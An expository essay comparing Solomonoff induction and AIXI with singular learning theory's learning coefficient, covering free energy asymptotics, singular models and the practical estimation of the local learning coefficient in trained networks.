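# The learning coefficient as a successor to Solomonoff's simplicity prior

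## Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the claim that something better has replaced them

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from and gives shorter programs more weight. Marcus Hutter later combined it with decision theory to define an ideal agent, AIXI, and researchers who worry about very capable AI have often used both as their model of perfect reasoning.

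Singular learning theory has a separate origin. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with his students and collaborators over some twenty years, as a theory of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameters give the same predictions. It measures complexity with a geometric number, the learning coefficient λ, which is lower when nearly optimal parameters fill more of the parameter space.

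In both Solomonoff's and Watanabe's theories, a learner starts with many hypotheses, reduces the weight of those that predict badly and ends up preferring the simple ones among those that predict well. For Solomonoff, a simple hypothesis is a short program, while for Watanabe it is, roughly, a large region of parameter space. Some researchers now treat the learning coefficient λ as the successor to program length, at least for reasoning about neural networks. Whether they are right depends on the exact role of program length in Solomonoff's theory.

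### Prediction with a Bayesian mixture

A predictor sees a sequence of bits one at a time and, before each bit, gives a probability to 1 and a probability to 0. Its loss on that step is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that came. It loses one bit if that probability was 1/2, two bits if it was 1/4, and nothing if it was 1. The probability p(x) that the predictor gives to a whole sequence x is the product of the probabilities it gave to each bit. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the total loss on x is −log₂ p(x).

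A Bayesian mixture is a predictor that averages many others. It starts from a list of hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, each a probability distribution over sequences, and a positive weight wᵢ for each, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The mixture gives the sequence x the probability

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

After each bit, Bayesian updating multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to that bit, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The rescaled weights are the posterior.

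Suppose there are only two hypotheses, a fair coin and a source that emits only 1s, with weight 1/2 each. After a single 1, the fair coin's weight drops to 1/3. After ten 1s it is 1/1025, and the mixture of the two hypotheses gives the next 1 a probability above 0.999. The total log loss over those ten 1s is ten bits for the fair coin, zero for the all-1s hypothesis, and just under one bit for the mixture. The mixture's total loss stays below one bit however long the run of 1s continues.

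That ceiling is an instance of a general rule, for which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a one-line proof. A sum of non-negative numbers is at least as large as any one of them, so ξ(x) ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x) for every hypothesis on the list. Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of hypothesis i + log₂(1/wᵢ).

A starting weight of 1/2 carries a penalty of one bit, and a starting weight of 1/1000 a penalty of about ten. The rule holds on every sequence, including untypical ones, and for any choice of positive weights, and its proof does not rely on simplicity.

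### Programs as hypotheses

A mixture is only guaranteed to predict well relative to the hypotheses it includes, so a universal predictor must include a great many. The obvious choice is to include every computable distribution, but a diagonal argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that no computable predictor succeeds on all computable sequences. Given any computable predictor, a program can run it and, at each step, output a bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of 1/2 or less. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor incurs a log loss of at least one bit at every step. Similar reasoning shows that no program can list all the computable distributions and nothing else.

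Solomonoff got round the listing problem by admitting programs that may get stuck and stop producing output, and Andrey Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin did so with full rigour. These programs are easy to list because the list is just all programs. A small drawback is that the probabilities of the two possible next bits may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance that the program stalls.

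The theory runs its programs on a universal Turing machine (UTM), a machine that can run any program given to it as a string of bits. The kind that Solomonoff's theory needs reads its input from left to right without going back, and writes its output in the same way without erasing. Now feed this machine coin flips instead of a program that somebody wrote. The chance that the first ℓ flips spell out a particular ℓ-bit program is 2^(−ℓ). The Solomonoff distribution M gives each string x the probability that the machine, on this random input, prints x first:

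M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that make the machine print x first.

Here, a program consists only of the bits the machine has read by the time it writes the last bit of x. Otherwise, the sum would count the same program many times, with different unread bits at its end.

Some of the programs in the sum print a fixed output. Troiani and Murfet (2026) point out in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* that others are samplers, which read their own code and then use the remaining coin flips for randomness. M therefore contains noisy hypotheses as well as deterministic ones.

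The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed UTM. A string of a million 1s has a short program, but a string of a million coin flips almost certainly doesn't, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. For a source μ that emits random data, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that turns random bits into samples from μ.

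M(x) adds up the contributions of every program for x, and the shortest program contributes the largest term. The number of bits by which a function would surprise Solomonoff induction depends on the combined weight of every program that computes the function. People sometimes say that Solomonoff induction puts its weight on the hypothesis with the lowest K among those that fit the data, but the essay *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* rejects this as false.

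*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) explains the factor 2^(−length) by counting. (SLT stands for singular learning theory, AIT for algorithmic information theory, the field to which K and M belong.) The argument gives equal weight to all strings of some large length N. If a program needs only K bits, the other N − K bits don't affect what the machine does, so at least 2^(N−K) strings behave identically. Their share of the total is at least 2^(−K). Short programs get more weight because there are more ways to write them, so a preference for simplicity doesn't have to be added by hand. Something similar happens in neural networks when weights can change without affecting the output.

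### The K(μ) guarantee

The central result about M needs only the ingredients above. Let μ be any source that a program can simulate. Random input to the machine begins with the shortest program for μ with probability 2^(−K(μ)). When it does, the machine samples from μ and prints x first with probability μ(x). M(x) adds up every way in which x can appear, so it is at least as large as the product of the two:

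M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x).

This property is called dominance. Negative logarithms turn it into a statement about loss:

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

The left side is M's total loss on x. The right side is the loss of a forecaster who knew the true source from the start, plus K(μ) bits. K(μ) does not depend on the length of x, so M's extra loss is at most K(μ) bits whether x has ten symbols or ten billion.

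Suppose that a 100-bit program simulates the source and no shorter one does. Its starting weight is 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31). If the source is deterministic, the informed forecaster loses nothing, and M loses at most 100 bits in total. M loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 100 times. It can give the correct bit a probability of 0.9 or less at most 657 times, since it loses at least 0.152 bits each time. If the source is noisy, M still loses at most 100 bits more than the informed forecaster. For example, if each symbol carries half a bit of unavoidable uncertainty, the informed forecaster loses about 500,000 bits on a million symbols, and M's extra loss is at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per symbol.

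M loses the 100 bits early, while its predictions come mostly from shorter programs, such as the one that copies coin flips straight to the output. On a deterministic source, the copying program loses one bit per symbol, so its weight halves each time relative to the 100-bit program. The 100-bit program overtakes it after roughly 100 symbols, so learning the source takes about as many bits of data as the program that generates it contains.

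When μ generates the data, the expected excess loss is also a sum over time of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far M's probability distribution for the next symbol is from μ's. These divergences are never negative and their sum never exceeds 100, so they must shrink towards zero, and M's predictions converge on the true ones.

This result does not assume that the data points are independent draws from one distribution, or that there are very many of them. Bushnaq notes that singular learning theory in its usual form assumes both. K(μ) enters the result only as the logarithm of a weight, which also matters for the comparison. The rule for mixtures would hold equally well with other weights, and some other number would then replace K(μ).

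### What the theory idealises

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present the universal prior as a way to reconcile Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations with William of Occam's advice to prefer the simplest. They suggest that Solomonoff has in effect solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, reports that many regard Solomonoff induction as a gold standard for formal theories of learning, although some results show that the predictor can fail.

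First, nobody can run Solomonoff induction. One can approach M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length) to a total whenever one of them prints x. The total climbs towards M(x), but we cannot tell how close it is, because a program that has not yet printed x may do so later. Predictions are even harder to approximate. The predicted probability of a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x), and the ratio of two increasing totals can rise or fall as the computation proceeds. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who wants a prediction therefore has to stop at some point and use the current value. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument defeats it.

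K also depends on the choice of UTM. If machine V can run an interpreter for machine U, any program for U also works on V with the interpreter in front of it. The complexity of x on V is therefore at most its complexity on U plus a constant c, the length of the interpreter. This is the invariance theorem. Because c is the same for every x, the choice of machine matters little for long data. A 1,000-bit interpreter adds at most 1,000 bits to the guarantee, or a millionth of a bit per symbol over a billion symbols.

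If one fixes the data first and chooses the machine afterwards, the gap between two machines can be as large as one likes, which is why Sterkenburg calls the constant "not innocuous". The source with the 100-bit program has a shortest program of a million bits on some contrived UTM. On that machine the guarantee still holds, but it is almost useless until the data run to millions of symbols. Critics therefore say that the subjective choice of a prior has returned as a choice of machine.

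Finally, the guarantee holds only if a program can simulate the source. That condition admits a very wide class of sources, but it is still an assumption about the world, and Sterkenburg finds it hard to evaluate.

### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff's M from prediction to action. In each round, the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs for whole environments, which take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. Each environment ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)), as in Solomonoff's mixture. AIXI uses these weights to average the total reward a plan would bring across all environments. It follows the plan with the highest average and revises the weights as observations come in. Rathmanner and Hutter explain the idea by saying it may be argued that optimal intelligence is nothing more than optimal inductive inference together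 with optimal decision making.

Acting adds a difficulty that prediction lacks. A predictor sees the same data whatever it predicts, but an agent's actions affect what it sees, so an agent with a wrong belief may never take the action that would correct it.

Agent foundations is the branch of AI alignment research that studies idealised reasoners and agents mathematically, and much of it, as Bushnaq remarks, builds on algorithmic information theory. AIXI probably appealed to early researchers in the field because it has an exact definition and covers every computable environment. It also has unlimited computing power, so its failures cannot be blamed on a shortage of computation or the details of one system. Researchers could start from a definite prior, in which a hypothesis's weight depends on the length of its program, when arguing about what a very capable learner would come to believe.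 The learning coefficient bears on the separate question of whether trained neural networks have anything like that prior.

### The successor claim

A network's hypotheses are settings of real-valued weights, and singular learning theory describes how a Bayesian posterior spreads over them. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who wrote the 2026 paper with Will Troiani, explained λ with a simple case in an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If the loss near its minimum looks like a sum of squares of some of the parameters, λ is half the number of squares. With ten parameters, λ is 5 if they all matter and 4 if two of them make no difference.

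On n data points, a Bayesian learner that averages over such parameters loses about λ log n more than the best single setting, whereas the extra loss of Solomonoff's mixture M is at most K(μ), however large n is. With λ = 5 and smaller terms left out, the learner's extra loss is about 100 bits at a million data points, which is also the most M could lose on the 100-bit source. At a trillion data points the learner's extra loss is about 200 bits, while the limit for M is still 100.

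In its mildest form, the successor claim is an analogy in which λ plays the role in network posteriors that K plays in M. Bushnaq's work supports the analogy by repeating the dominance proof with integrals over network weights in place of sums over programs. The number of bits needed to specify a good network's weights to a chosen tolerance replaces K(μ). This number is closely related to the volumes that define λ, but Bushnaq's volume includes only networks that agree with the good one on every possible input, while the volumes behind λ require agreement only on average over the training distribution. The analogy also concerns Bayesian posteriors, while engineers train networks by gradient descent. Murfet told Filan that he did not expect anyone to settle the relation between the two soon. On this reading, an argument about short programs suggests a parallel argument about networks, which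 someone still has to make.

A firmer version connects the two by inequalities. Troiani and Murfet take any Bayesian model that meets certain computability conditions and construct a single program that behaves like a Bayesian learner over its parameters. Because M dominates this program, M's total loss on n independent data points is at most the best parameter's loss plus λ log n and some smaller terms, including a constant for the description of the model. This is only an upper bound, since M also contains every other program and may do far better than the model, so it does not make λ an estimate of K.

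In public discussion with Bushnaq, Murfet has gone further and argued that λ is more basic than K. In his view, K is central to Solomonoff's theory because the theory uses a countable class of hypotheses, whereas in a continuous class the prior affects only a term that stays constant as the data grow. If he is right, arguments that begin from the shortest program that fits the data need a different starting point when the learner is a neural network. Lu, a computer scientist at Princeton, describes countability as historically the only condition under which theorists could guarantee a finite number of errors, and gives Solomonoff induction as the example. This fits Murfet's explanation, but it is also a reason to keep the countable class.

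Bushnaq answered that K need not come in through a deliberate choice of weights, because even a uniform prior over the parameters of a network that can simulate a UTM would favour short programs. The network would store programs in its parameters, and a shorter program would leave more of them free to vary. He has not been able to prove this for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *From SLT to AIT* states the corresponding claim as a conjecture, which he expects to fail for network architectures in general.

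## The learning coefficient and the price of complexity in Bayesian learning

Murfet and Bushnaq disagree about how λ relates to program length, but they mean the same quantity by it. Its definition starts from Bayesian learning over the parameters of a network. Take a network with d parameters and write w for one complete setting of them. Each w is a hypothesis, which gives every data point x a probability p(x|w). A prior density φ(w) spreads the initial probability over all settings. After n data points, the posterior density at w is proportional to

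φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w)),

where Lₙ(w) is the average loss of w on those points. The integral of this expression over all w is Zₙ, the probability that the whole mixture gives to the data, and the free energy Fₙ is −log Zₙ. The free energy is therefore the total loss of a learner that averages over all its parameters. Logarithms from here on are natural, so losses come in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

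The guarantee for Solomonoff's mixture rests on the positive weight of each single program. A single setting of real-valued parameters has prior probability zero, so the same argument would give an infinite penalty. It still works for a neighbourhood. Over n data points, a network whose average loss is within 1/n of the best loses at most one nat more than the best network. If V(1/n) is the prior probability of all such networks together, then, sampling noise aside, the learner's total loss is at most

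n × (best loss) + 1 + log(1/V(1/n)).

The price of complexity is the logarithm of a volume, and it depends on how fast that volume shrinks as n grows.

### Half of log n for each parameter

Suppose that exactly one setting w₀ is best and that the loss rises quadratically in every direction around it. Keeping the excess loss below 1/n then restricts each parameter to an interval whose width is proportional to 1/√n. With d parameters the volume is proportional to n^(−d/2), and the penalty is (d/2) log n. The statistician Gideon Schwarz published the resulting formula in 1978 as the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

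Fₙ ≈ n Lₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n,

where ŵ is the setting that fits the data best.

*DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, an explanatory essay, applies the BIC to noisy points from a quadratic curve. A cubic fits the points slightly better than a quadratic, with an average loss of 0.9280 against 0.9283, but its extra parameter raises the BIC from 62.80 to 64.83. A straight line has one parameter fewer than the quadratic, but its higher loss of 0.9668 raises the BIC to 63.09. The quadratic has the lowest BIC, so the criterion selects the correct degree.

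Taken at face value, the formula gives absurd results for neural networks. A network with a million parameters would have a penalty of about 6.9 million nats on a million data points, or 6.9 nats per point. A classifier that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a loss of only 2.3 nats per point.

### Singular models

The BIC fails because networks do not satisfy its assumptions. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) calls a data source regular for a model if exactly one parameter setting minimises the loss and the loss curves upwards there in every direction (the Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives, is positive definite). All other cases are singular. Models with layers, hidden variables or grammatical rules are generally singular.

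A network with two parameters shows the problem. Given an input x, it predicts w₁w₂x, and the observed output is modeled as this prediction plus Gaussian noise. If the true output does not depend on x, the excess loss is proportional to w₁²w₂². When w₁ is 0, w₂ can take any value without changing any prediction, and vice versa. This freedom is called degeneracy. The best settings form two crossing lines instead of a single point, and near the crossing no bell-shaped curve approximates the posterior, however much data there is.

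### Volume scaling

Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all settings with excess loss below ε. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, derives the general law for small ε:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a constant, the exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is the multiplicity, a whole number between 1 and d. Watanabe calls λ the real log canonical threshold, a term from algebraic geometry. A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so many nearly optimal settings remain.

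Three small loss functions show how the law works, with a uniform prior throughout.

- For w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε. Hence λ = 1 and m = 1. This is the regular value d/2 for two parameters.
- For w⁴, the settings lie between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. At ε = 0.0001 the interval has length 0.2, ten times the length for w².
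- For w₁²w₂² on the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, the condition is |w₁w₂| < √ε. The area is 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε), and for small ε the second term dominates, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

The logarithm in the last case comes from the crossing, where the valleys along the two axes widen and merge. At ε = 0.0001 the region covers 5.6% of the square. A single straight valley, with loss w₁², would cover 1%, and the disc covers about 0.008%.

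When the loss is a sum of squares, the case Murfet described to Filan, λ is half the number of parameters that affect the loss. This rule fails for the one-parameter loss w⁴, where λ is 1/4. Any move away from the single minimum raises the loss, so the parameter counts and the rule gives 1/2. Counting only directions with nonzero second derivative at the minimum gives 0.

At the origin, where the valleys of w₁²w₂² cross, all second derivatives vanish, so the second-order count is again 0, although λ is 1/2. Counting the exactly free directions gives 1/2 but misses m. For w₁²w₂⁴, an example from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023), the same count gives 1/2, but λ is 1/4. Some earlier researchers measured the flatness of a minimum by adding half the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant to the BIC penalty. Lau and colleagues point out that this term is ill-defined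 for neural networks. A single direction with zero curvature makes the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity.

### Calculating λ

Watanabe's general method relies on a theorem that the mathematician Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. For any analytic loss, meaning one that a power series represents around each point, there are new coordinates u in which the excess loss is a plain product,

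u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) · … · u_d^(2k_d),

up to a factor that never reaches zero. The change of coordinates also distorts volumes, by a factor proportional to |u₁^h₁ · … · u_d^h_d|. For each coordinate one computes (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). The smallest of these numbers is λ, and m is how many coordinates attain it. If several patches of coordinates are necessary, λ is the minimum over all of them, and m is the largest count in any one patch.

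The losses w⁴ and w₁²w₂² already have the product form. For w⁴, k = 2 and h = 0, so λ = 1/4. For w₁²w₂², both coordinates give 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The round bowl w₁² + w₂² needs the substitution w₁ = u₁, w₂ = u₁u₂, which turns the loss into u₁²(1 + u₂²) and multiplies areas by |u₁|. Then k₁ = 1, h₁ = 1 and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which matches the area of the disc.

Watanabe also finds that λ = 3/4 and m = 1 for a small neural network with three parameters, whose excess loss is (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Its penalty is therefore half the (3/2) log n of a regular three-parameter model. λ is strictly below d/2 whenever the Hessian is degenerate at some best setting to which the prior gives positive density. Mathematicians have found exact values of λ for deep linear networks, mixture models, hidden Markov models and several others, but for most practical networks researchers have to estimate it by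 numerical sampling.

The learning coefficient λ also depends on the data source. Suppose a model predicts y = ab²x plus noise. If the true y does not depend on x, the excess loss is proportional to a²b⁴ and λ is 1/4. If the true relation is y = x plus noise, the best parameters form the smooth curve ab² = 1. The excess loss is zero on this curve and grows quadratically as the parameters move away from it, at least nearby, so λ is 1/2. The same model therefore has a larger complexity penalty in the second case.

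The prior usually affects only the constant c, which supports Murfet's remark that in a continuous class the prior shifts the loss by a fixed amount. Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice, is an exception. It is zero at singularities, and according to Watanabe, λ is then at least d/2. The lower complexity penalty for singular models therefore requires a prior that is nonzero at the singularities.

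### Watanabe's free energy formula

If we put ε = 1/n into the volume law, the logarithm of the volume yields a penalty of λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a constant. Watanabe's theorem confirms this estimate for random data:

Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Rₙ,

where w₀ is a best setting and Rₙ is a random remainder that does not grow with n.

Direct integration over the square from −1 to 1, with a uniform prior and no sampling noise, shows how large the terms are. Both models have two parameters, but after a million data points the extra loss is about 5.0 nats for w₁²w₂² and about 14.1 for the round bowl. The λ and m terms account for 4.3 and 13.8 of these nats, leaving less than one nat in each case.

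Troiani and Murfet set out the theorem's conditions in full. The data points must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. The parameters must lie in a closed and bounded set, and the log-probabilities must depend on them analytically. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative inputs with zero, have kinks and may not satisfy the analyticity condition, although researchers have worked out λ for some of them. Lau and colleagues note that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for many of the results.

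The condition of relatively finite variance is harder to judge. It requires that, for each setting w, the mean squared difference between the log-probabilities given by w and by the best setting be at most a constant times the excess loss of w. It holds if some setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. Otherwise it can fail, and the free energy then behaves differently. Lau and colleagues consider it unclear how reasonable the assumption is for experiments on real data.

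Finally, n has to be large. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, acknowledges that in a deep network even a huge sample is far smaller than infinity. The remainder stays bounded as n grows, but the theorem does not give its size at any particular n. For a network with billions of parameters, the remainder could well exceed λ log n on any realistic dataset. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes Watanabe's theory as inherently asymptotic and develops a version for finite samples.

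### Error on new data

The free energy also determines how well the learner predicts the next data point. Because Fₙ is the total loss on n points, the expected loss on point n + 1 is the expected increase from Fₙ to Fₙ₊₁. The term λ log n increases by about λ/n, and the log log n term by much less. Watanabe proves the corresponding result:

expected loss on new data = L(w₀) + λ/n + smaller terms,

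where L(w₀) is the lowest loss that any setting achieves on the true distribution. With λ = 5 the excess is 0.005 nats per point after 1,000 data points and 0.000005 after a million. In a regular model with d parameters it is d/(2n), so a singular model with the same number of parameters does better.

The λ/n result applies to a learner that averages its predictions over the posterior. In singular models, choosing the single best-fitting setting gives a lower loss on the training data but a higher loss on new data than averaging does, which Watanabe considers a reason to prefer Bayesian inference. Gradient descent also produces a single setting, so its unsettled relation to the posterior matters for this result too. The result also assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so it gives no guarantee about behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

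### The local learning coefficient

A trained network is one point in parameter space, and it may not be a best setting. Lau and colleagues therefore define a local learning coefficient (LLC) around a local minimum w* of the loss. They draw a ball around w* small enough that no setting inside has a lower loss. V(ε) is now the volume of settings in the ball whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*, and the exponent of this volume is the LLC, λ(w*). The global λ is the smallest LLC among the best settings, because for small ε the slowest-shrinking volume dominates the total.

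The LLC does not change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Near w*, such a change multiplies volumes by factors that stay between two positive constants, which does not affect the exponent. Hessian-based measures of flatness lack this property, so rescaling a network's parameters can change them even when the network computes the same function.

The local free energy has the same form as the global one, n Lₙ(w*) + λ(w*) log n plus lower-order terms. This requires relatively finite variance within the ball and a w* at least as degenerate as any other minimum there with the same loss.

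### When accuracy overtakes simplicity

The posterior probability of a region is proportional to exp(−F), where F is the region's local free energy. Watanabe divides the parameter space into finitely many regions and shows that the total free energy equals that of the region with the smallest n × loss + λ log n, up to terms of order log log n. A simple but inaccurate region can hold nearly all the posterior at first, because its smaller λ log n term outweighs its slightly higher loss. Since n grows faster than log n, the more accurate region eventually holds nearly all of it instead.

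Suppose region A's loss is 0.01 lower than region B's and its learning coefficient is 10 higher. A overtakes B when 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, at about 9,100 samples. In the table, the remaining terms of the formula are assumed to be equal for both regions.

| Samples n | Extra loss of B, 0.01n (nats) | Extra complexity of A, 10 log n (nats) | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69.1 | more than 10²⁵ to 1 for B |
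| 8,000 | 80 | 89.9 | about 19,000 to 1 for B |
| 9,118 | 91.2 | 91.2 | even |
| 10,000 | 100 | 92.1 | about 2,700 to 1 for A |
| 20,000 | 200 | 99.0 | more than 10⁴³ to 1 for A |

Between 8,000 and 10,000 samples, nearly all the posterior moves from one region to the other.

The crossover point is much less certain than it looks in the table. If the constant terms favoured B by 20 nats, the crossover would come at about 11,300 samples, and if they favoured A by as much, at about 6,800. If the difference between the two regions' losses has a standard deviation of 0.1 across data points, the accumulated sampling noise at 9,100 samples is about 9.5 nats, which can also move the crossover by roughly a thousand samples in either direction.

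*DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* tests the idea on a model with one parameter and two minima, where a computer can evaluate the integrals without the asymptotic formula. When both minima are equally accurate, the posterior gives more probability to the flatter one at every sample size tested. When the flatter minimum is slightly less accurate, it has more posterior probability at small n but less at large n. The model leaves out the random fluctuations of real data, so the test illustrates the mechanism but cannot confirm that large networks follow it.

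In Solomonoff's mixture, a program that is 0.01 nats per data point more accurate than another and 132 bits longer also overtakes it at about 9,100 samples, but the penalty for its extra length does not grow with n.

Watanabe sees the posterior's sudden jumps as one of the problems that singularities create for AI alignment, because they make it hard to tell whether a learning process has gone wrong. He adds that many parameter settings implement the same function, so inspecting them does not reveal whether a model has learned what its designers intended.

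## Measuring the learning coefficient in trained networks

No algorithm can compute K, and it is rarely possible to prove that a short program for an object is the shortest. The learning coefficient is easier to estimate because its local version, the LLC, depends only on how the loss behaves near one trained network. Anyone with the weights, some data and a way to compute gradients can try to estimate it. This is much of the practical case for λ as a successor to program length, so that case depends on how reliable the estimates are.

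### The estimator

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by disturbing a trained network at random and recording how much its loss rises. If the weights can move freely in many directions, the rise is small. They draw the disturbed settings w from a distribution around the trained setting w*, with density proportional to

exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²).

The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. The last term is a restoring force of strength γ. It keeps the samples near w* and replaces the ball in the definition of the LLC. The estimate is

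λ̂(w*) = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

This recovers λ because of the volume law. If the volume of settings with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, the excess losses of the samples follow a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying that mean by nβ gives λ. For example, when the loss is w², the samples are normally distributed around 0 with variance 1/(2nβ). The average loss is therefore 1/(2nβ), and the estimate is 1/2, the correct value.

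Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, following a theorem of Watanabe's. Under the conditions of his theory, this makes the estimate unbiased in the limit of large n. With β = 1, random variation in the dataset would cause an error in the estimate that more data would not reduce. For a million data points, β is about 0.072 and nβ about 72,000. The average rise in loss for a network with λ = 5 is then only 0.00007 nats per data point, and an error of 0.00001 in that rise changes the estimate by 0.7.

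Nobody can compute the average exactly for a large network. Lau and colleagues approximate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), an algorithm that Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh published in 2011. A chain of settings starts at w* and repeats one step many times:

1. Take a small random batch of data, compute the downhill gradient of its average loss and multiply it by nβ, as if the batch were the whole dataset.
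2. Add the pull γ(w* − w) back towards the starting point.
3. Move the weights by η/2 times this total, where η is the step size, and add independent Gaussian noise of variance η to every weight.

The program records the batch loss at each step, discards the early part of the chain and averages the rest. Each step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training.

### Settings that change the answer

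The user has to choose several numbers, and a bad choice often produces a plausible figure instead of an obvious failure.

| Setting | Values in experiments by Lau and colleagues | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size η | 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ for deep linear networks | The chain does not spread out fully and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors raise the estimate, or the chain diverges |
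| Chain length | 10,000 to 50,000 steps, with the first 90% discarded | The estimate is too low | Wasted computing time |
| Restoring force γ | 1 for deep linear networks, 100 for a language model | The chain can drift to a region of lower loss, which makes the estimate too low or even negative | The force hides the shape of the loss and the estimate is too low |
| Inverse temperature β | 1/log n for deep linear networks | The chain can become unstable | Watanabe's theorem no longer applies |

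Lau and colleagues recommend checking the step size with a measure from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), an older method that rejects some steps to correct numerical errors. SGLD accepts every step, but the user can still compute MALA's acceptance probability and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. They advise larger steps when the average falls below that range, but this appears to be a slip, since larger steps cause more numerical error.

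The restoring force determines which directions count as free. Suppose the excess loss along one direction is aw². Its exact contribution to λ is 1/2, but the estimator gives

½ × 2nβa/(2nβa + γ).

With a million data points and a = 0.000007, the result is about 0.25 for γ = 1 and 0.005 for γ = 100. A large network may have a great many such weakly curved directions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that changing only the sampler's settings, with the trained model fixed, changed the estimated LLC by orders of magnitude, with a log-linear relation between γ and the estimate. Two estimates can be meaningfully compared only if they use the same settings.

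The theoretical value of β, 1/log n, is not always usable. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which estimates the LLC for the Pythia family of open language models, reports that this value was too small for stable estimation and that other values change the result. The estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. For their own language model, Lau and colleagues used β = 1/log 100, about 0.22, where 100 was the training batch size. I would not put estimates made with such values of β into the free energy formula as if they were λ.

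The estimator also assumes that w* is a local minimum, but the weights of a network in the middle of training usually are not. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, analyzes the case of a slope with no curvature. The samples drift downhill, so their average loss falls below the loss at w* and the estimate is negative. Its size depends on the steepness of the slope and the strength of the restoring force.

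Imai proposed an alternative in 2019 that avoids the baseline. The gamma distribution has variance λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance of the loss by (nβ)² also gives λ. In practice the loss of each sample is computed on small batches, whose noise adds to the variance. Cai measured this noise by evaluating the same setting on several batches, in five training runs of small networks on handwritten digits. At epoch 40 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the noise made up 77.5% of the raw figure. Between epochs 40 and 100 the raw figure fell in all five runs, whereas the corrected one dipped in mid-training and then rose. This is a single-author preprint on small networks, but it shows a case where measurement noise hid the direction of change. A slope in the loss also makes the variance-based figure too high, and the correction doesn't remove this effect.

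### Tests against known values

Checking an estimator requires networks whose λ is known. The largest available are deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices and have no nonlinear steps. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the loss of a deep linear network is highly degenerate. Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficient of these networks in 2024. A network with two layers of 100 × 100 weights has 20,000 weights, and a regular model of that size would have λ = 10,000. Aoyagi's formula gives 5,000 if the target matrix has full rank and 3,750 if it is zero.

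Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, with 54 to 100 networks in each. The estimates closely matched the theoretical values across all sizes, including when SGD had found w*. Lau and colleagues plot the relative errors but don't give them as numbers. One weakness of the test is that Aoyagi's formula gives the global λ, the lowest LLC among the best settings, while the estimates were made at best settings picked at random, whose true LLC could be higher.

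In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) closed this gap by computing the exact LLC at each point they tested. They compared five samplers on the most degenerate points of networks with up to 100 million parameters, and on more typical points of networks with up to about 10,000. Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD's chains diverged at those step sizes. SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical points but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. Versions that adapt the step size to each weight worked over a wider range of settings but overestimated the LLC at typical points.

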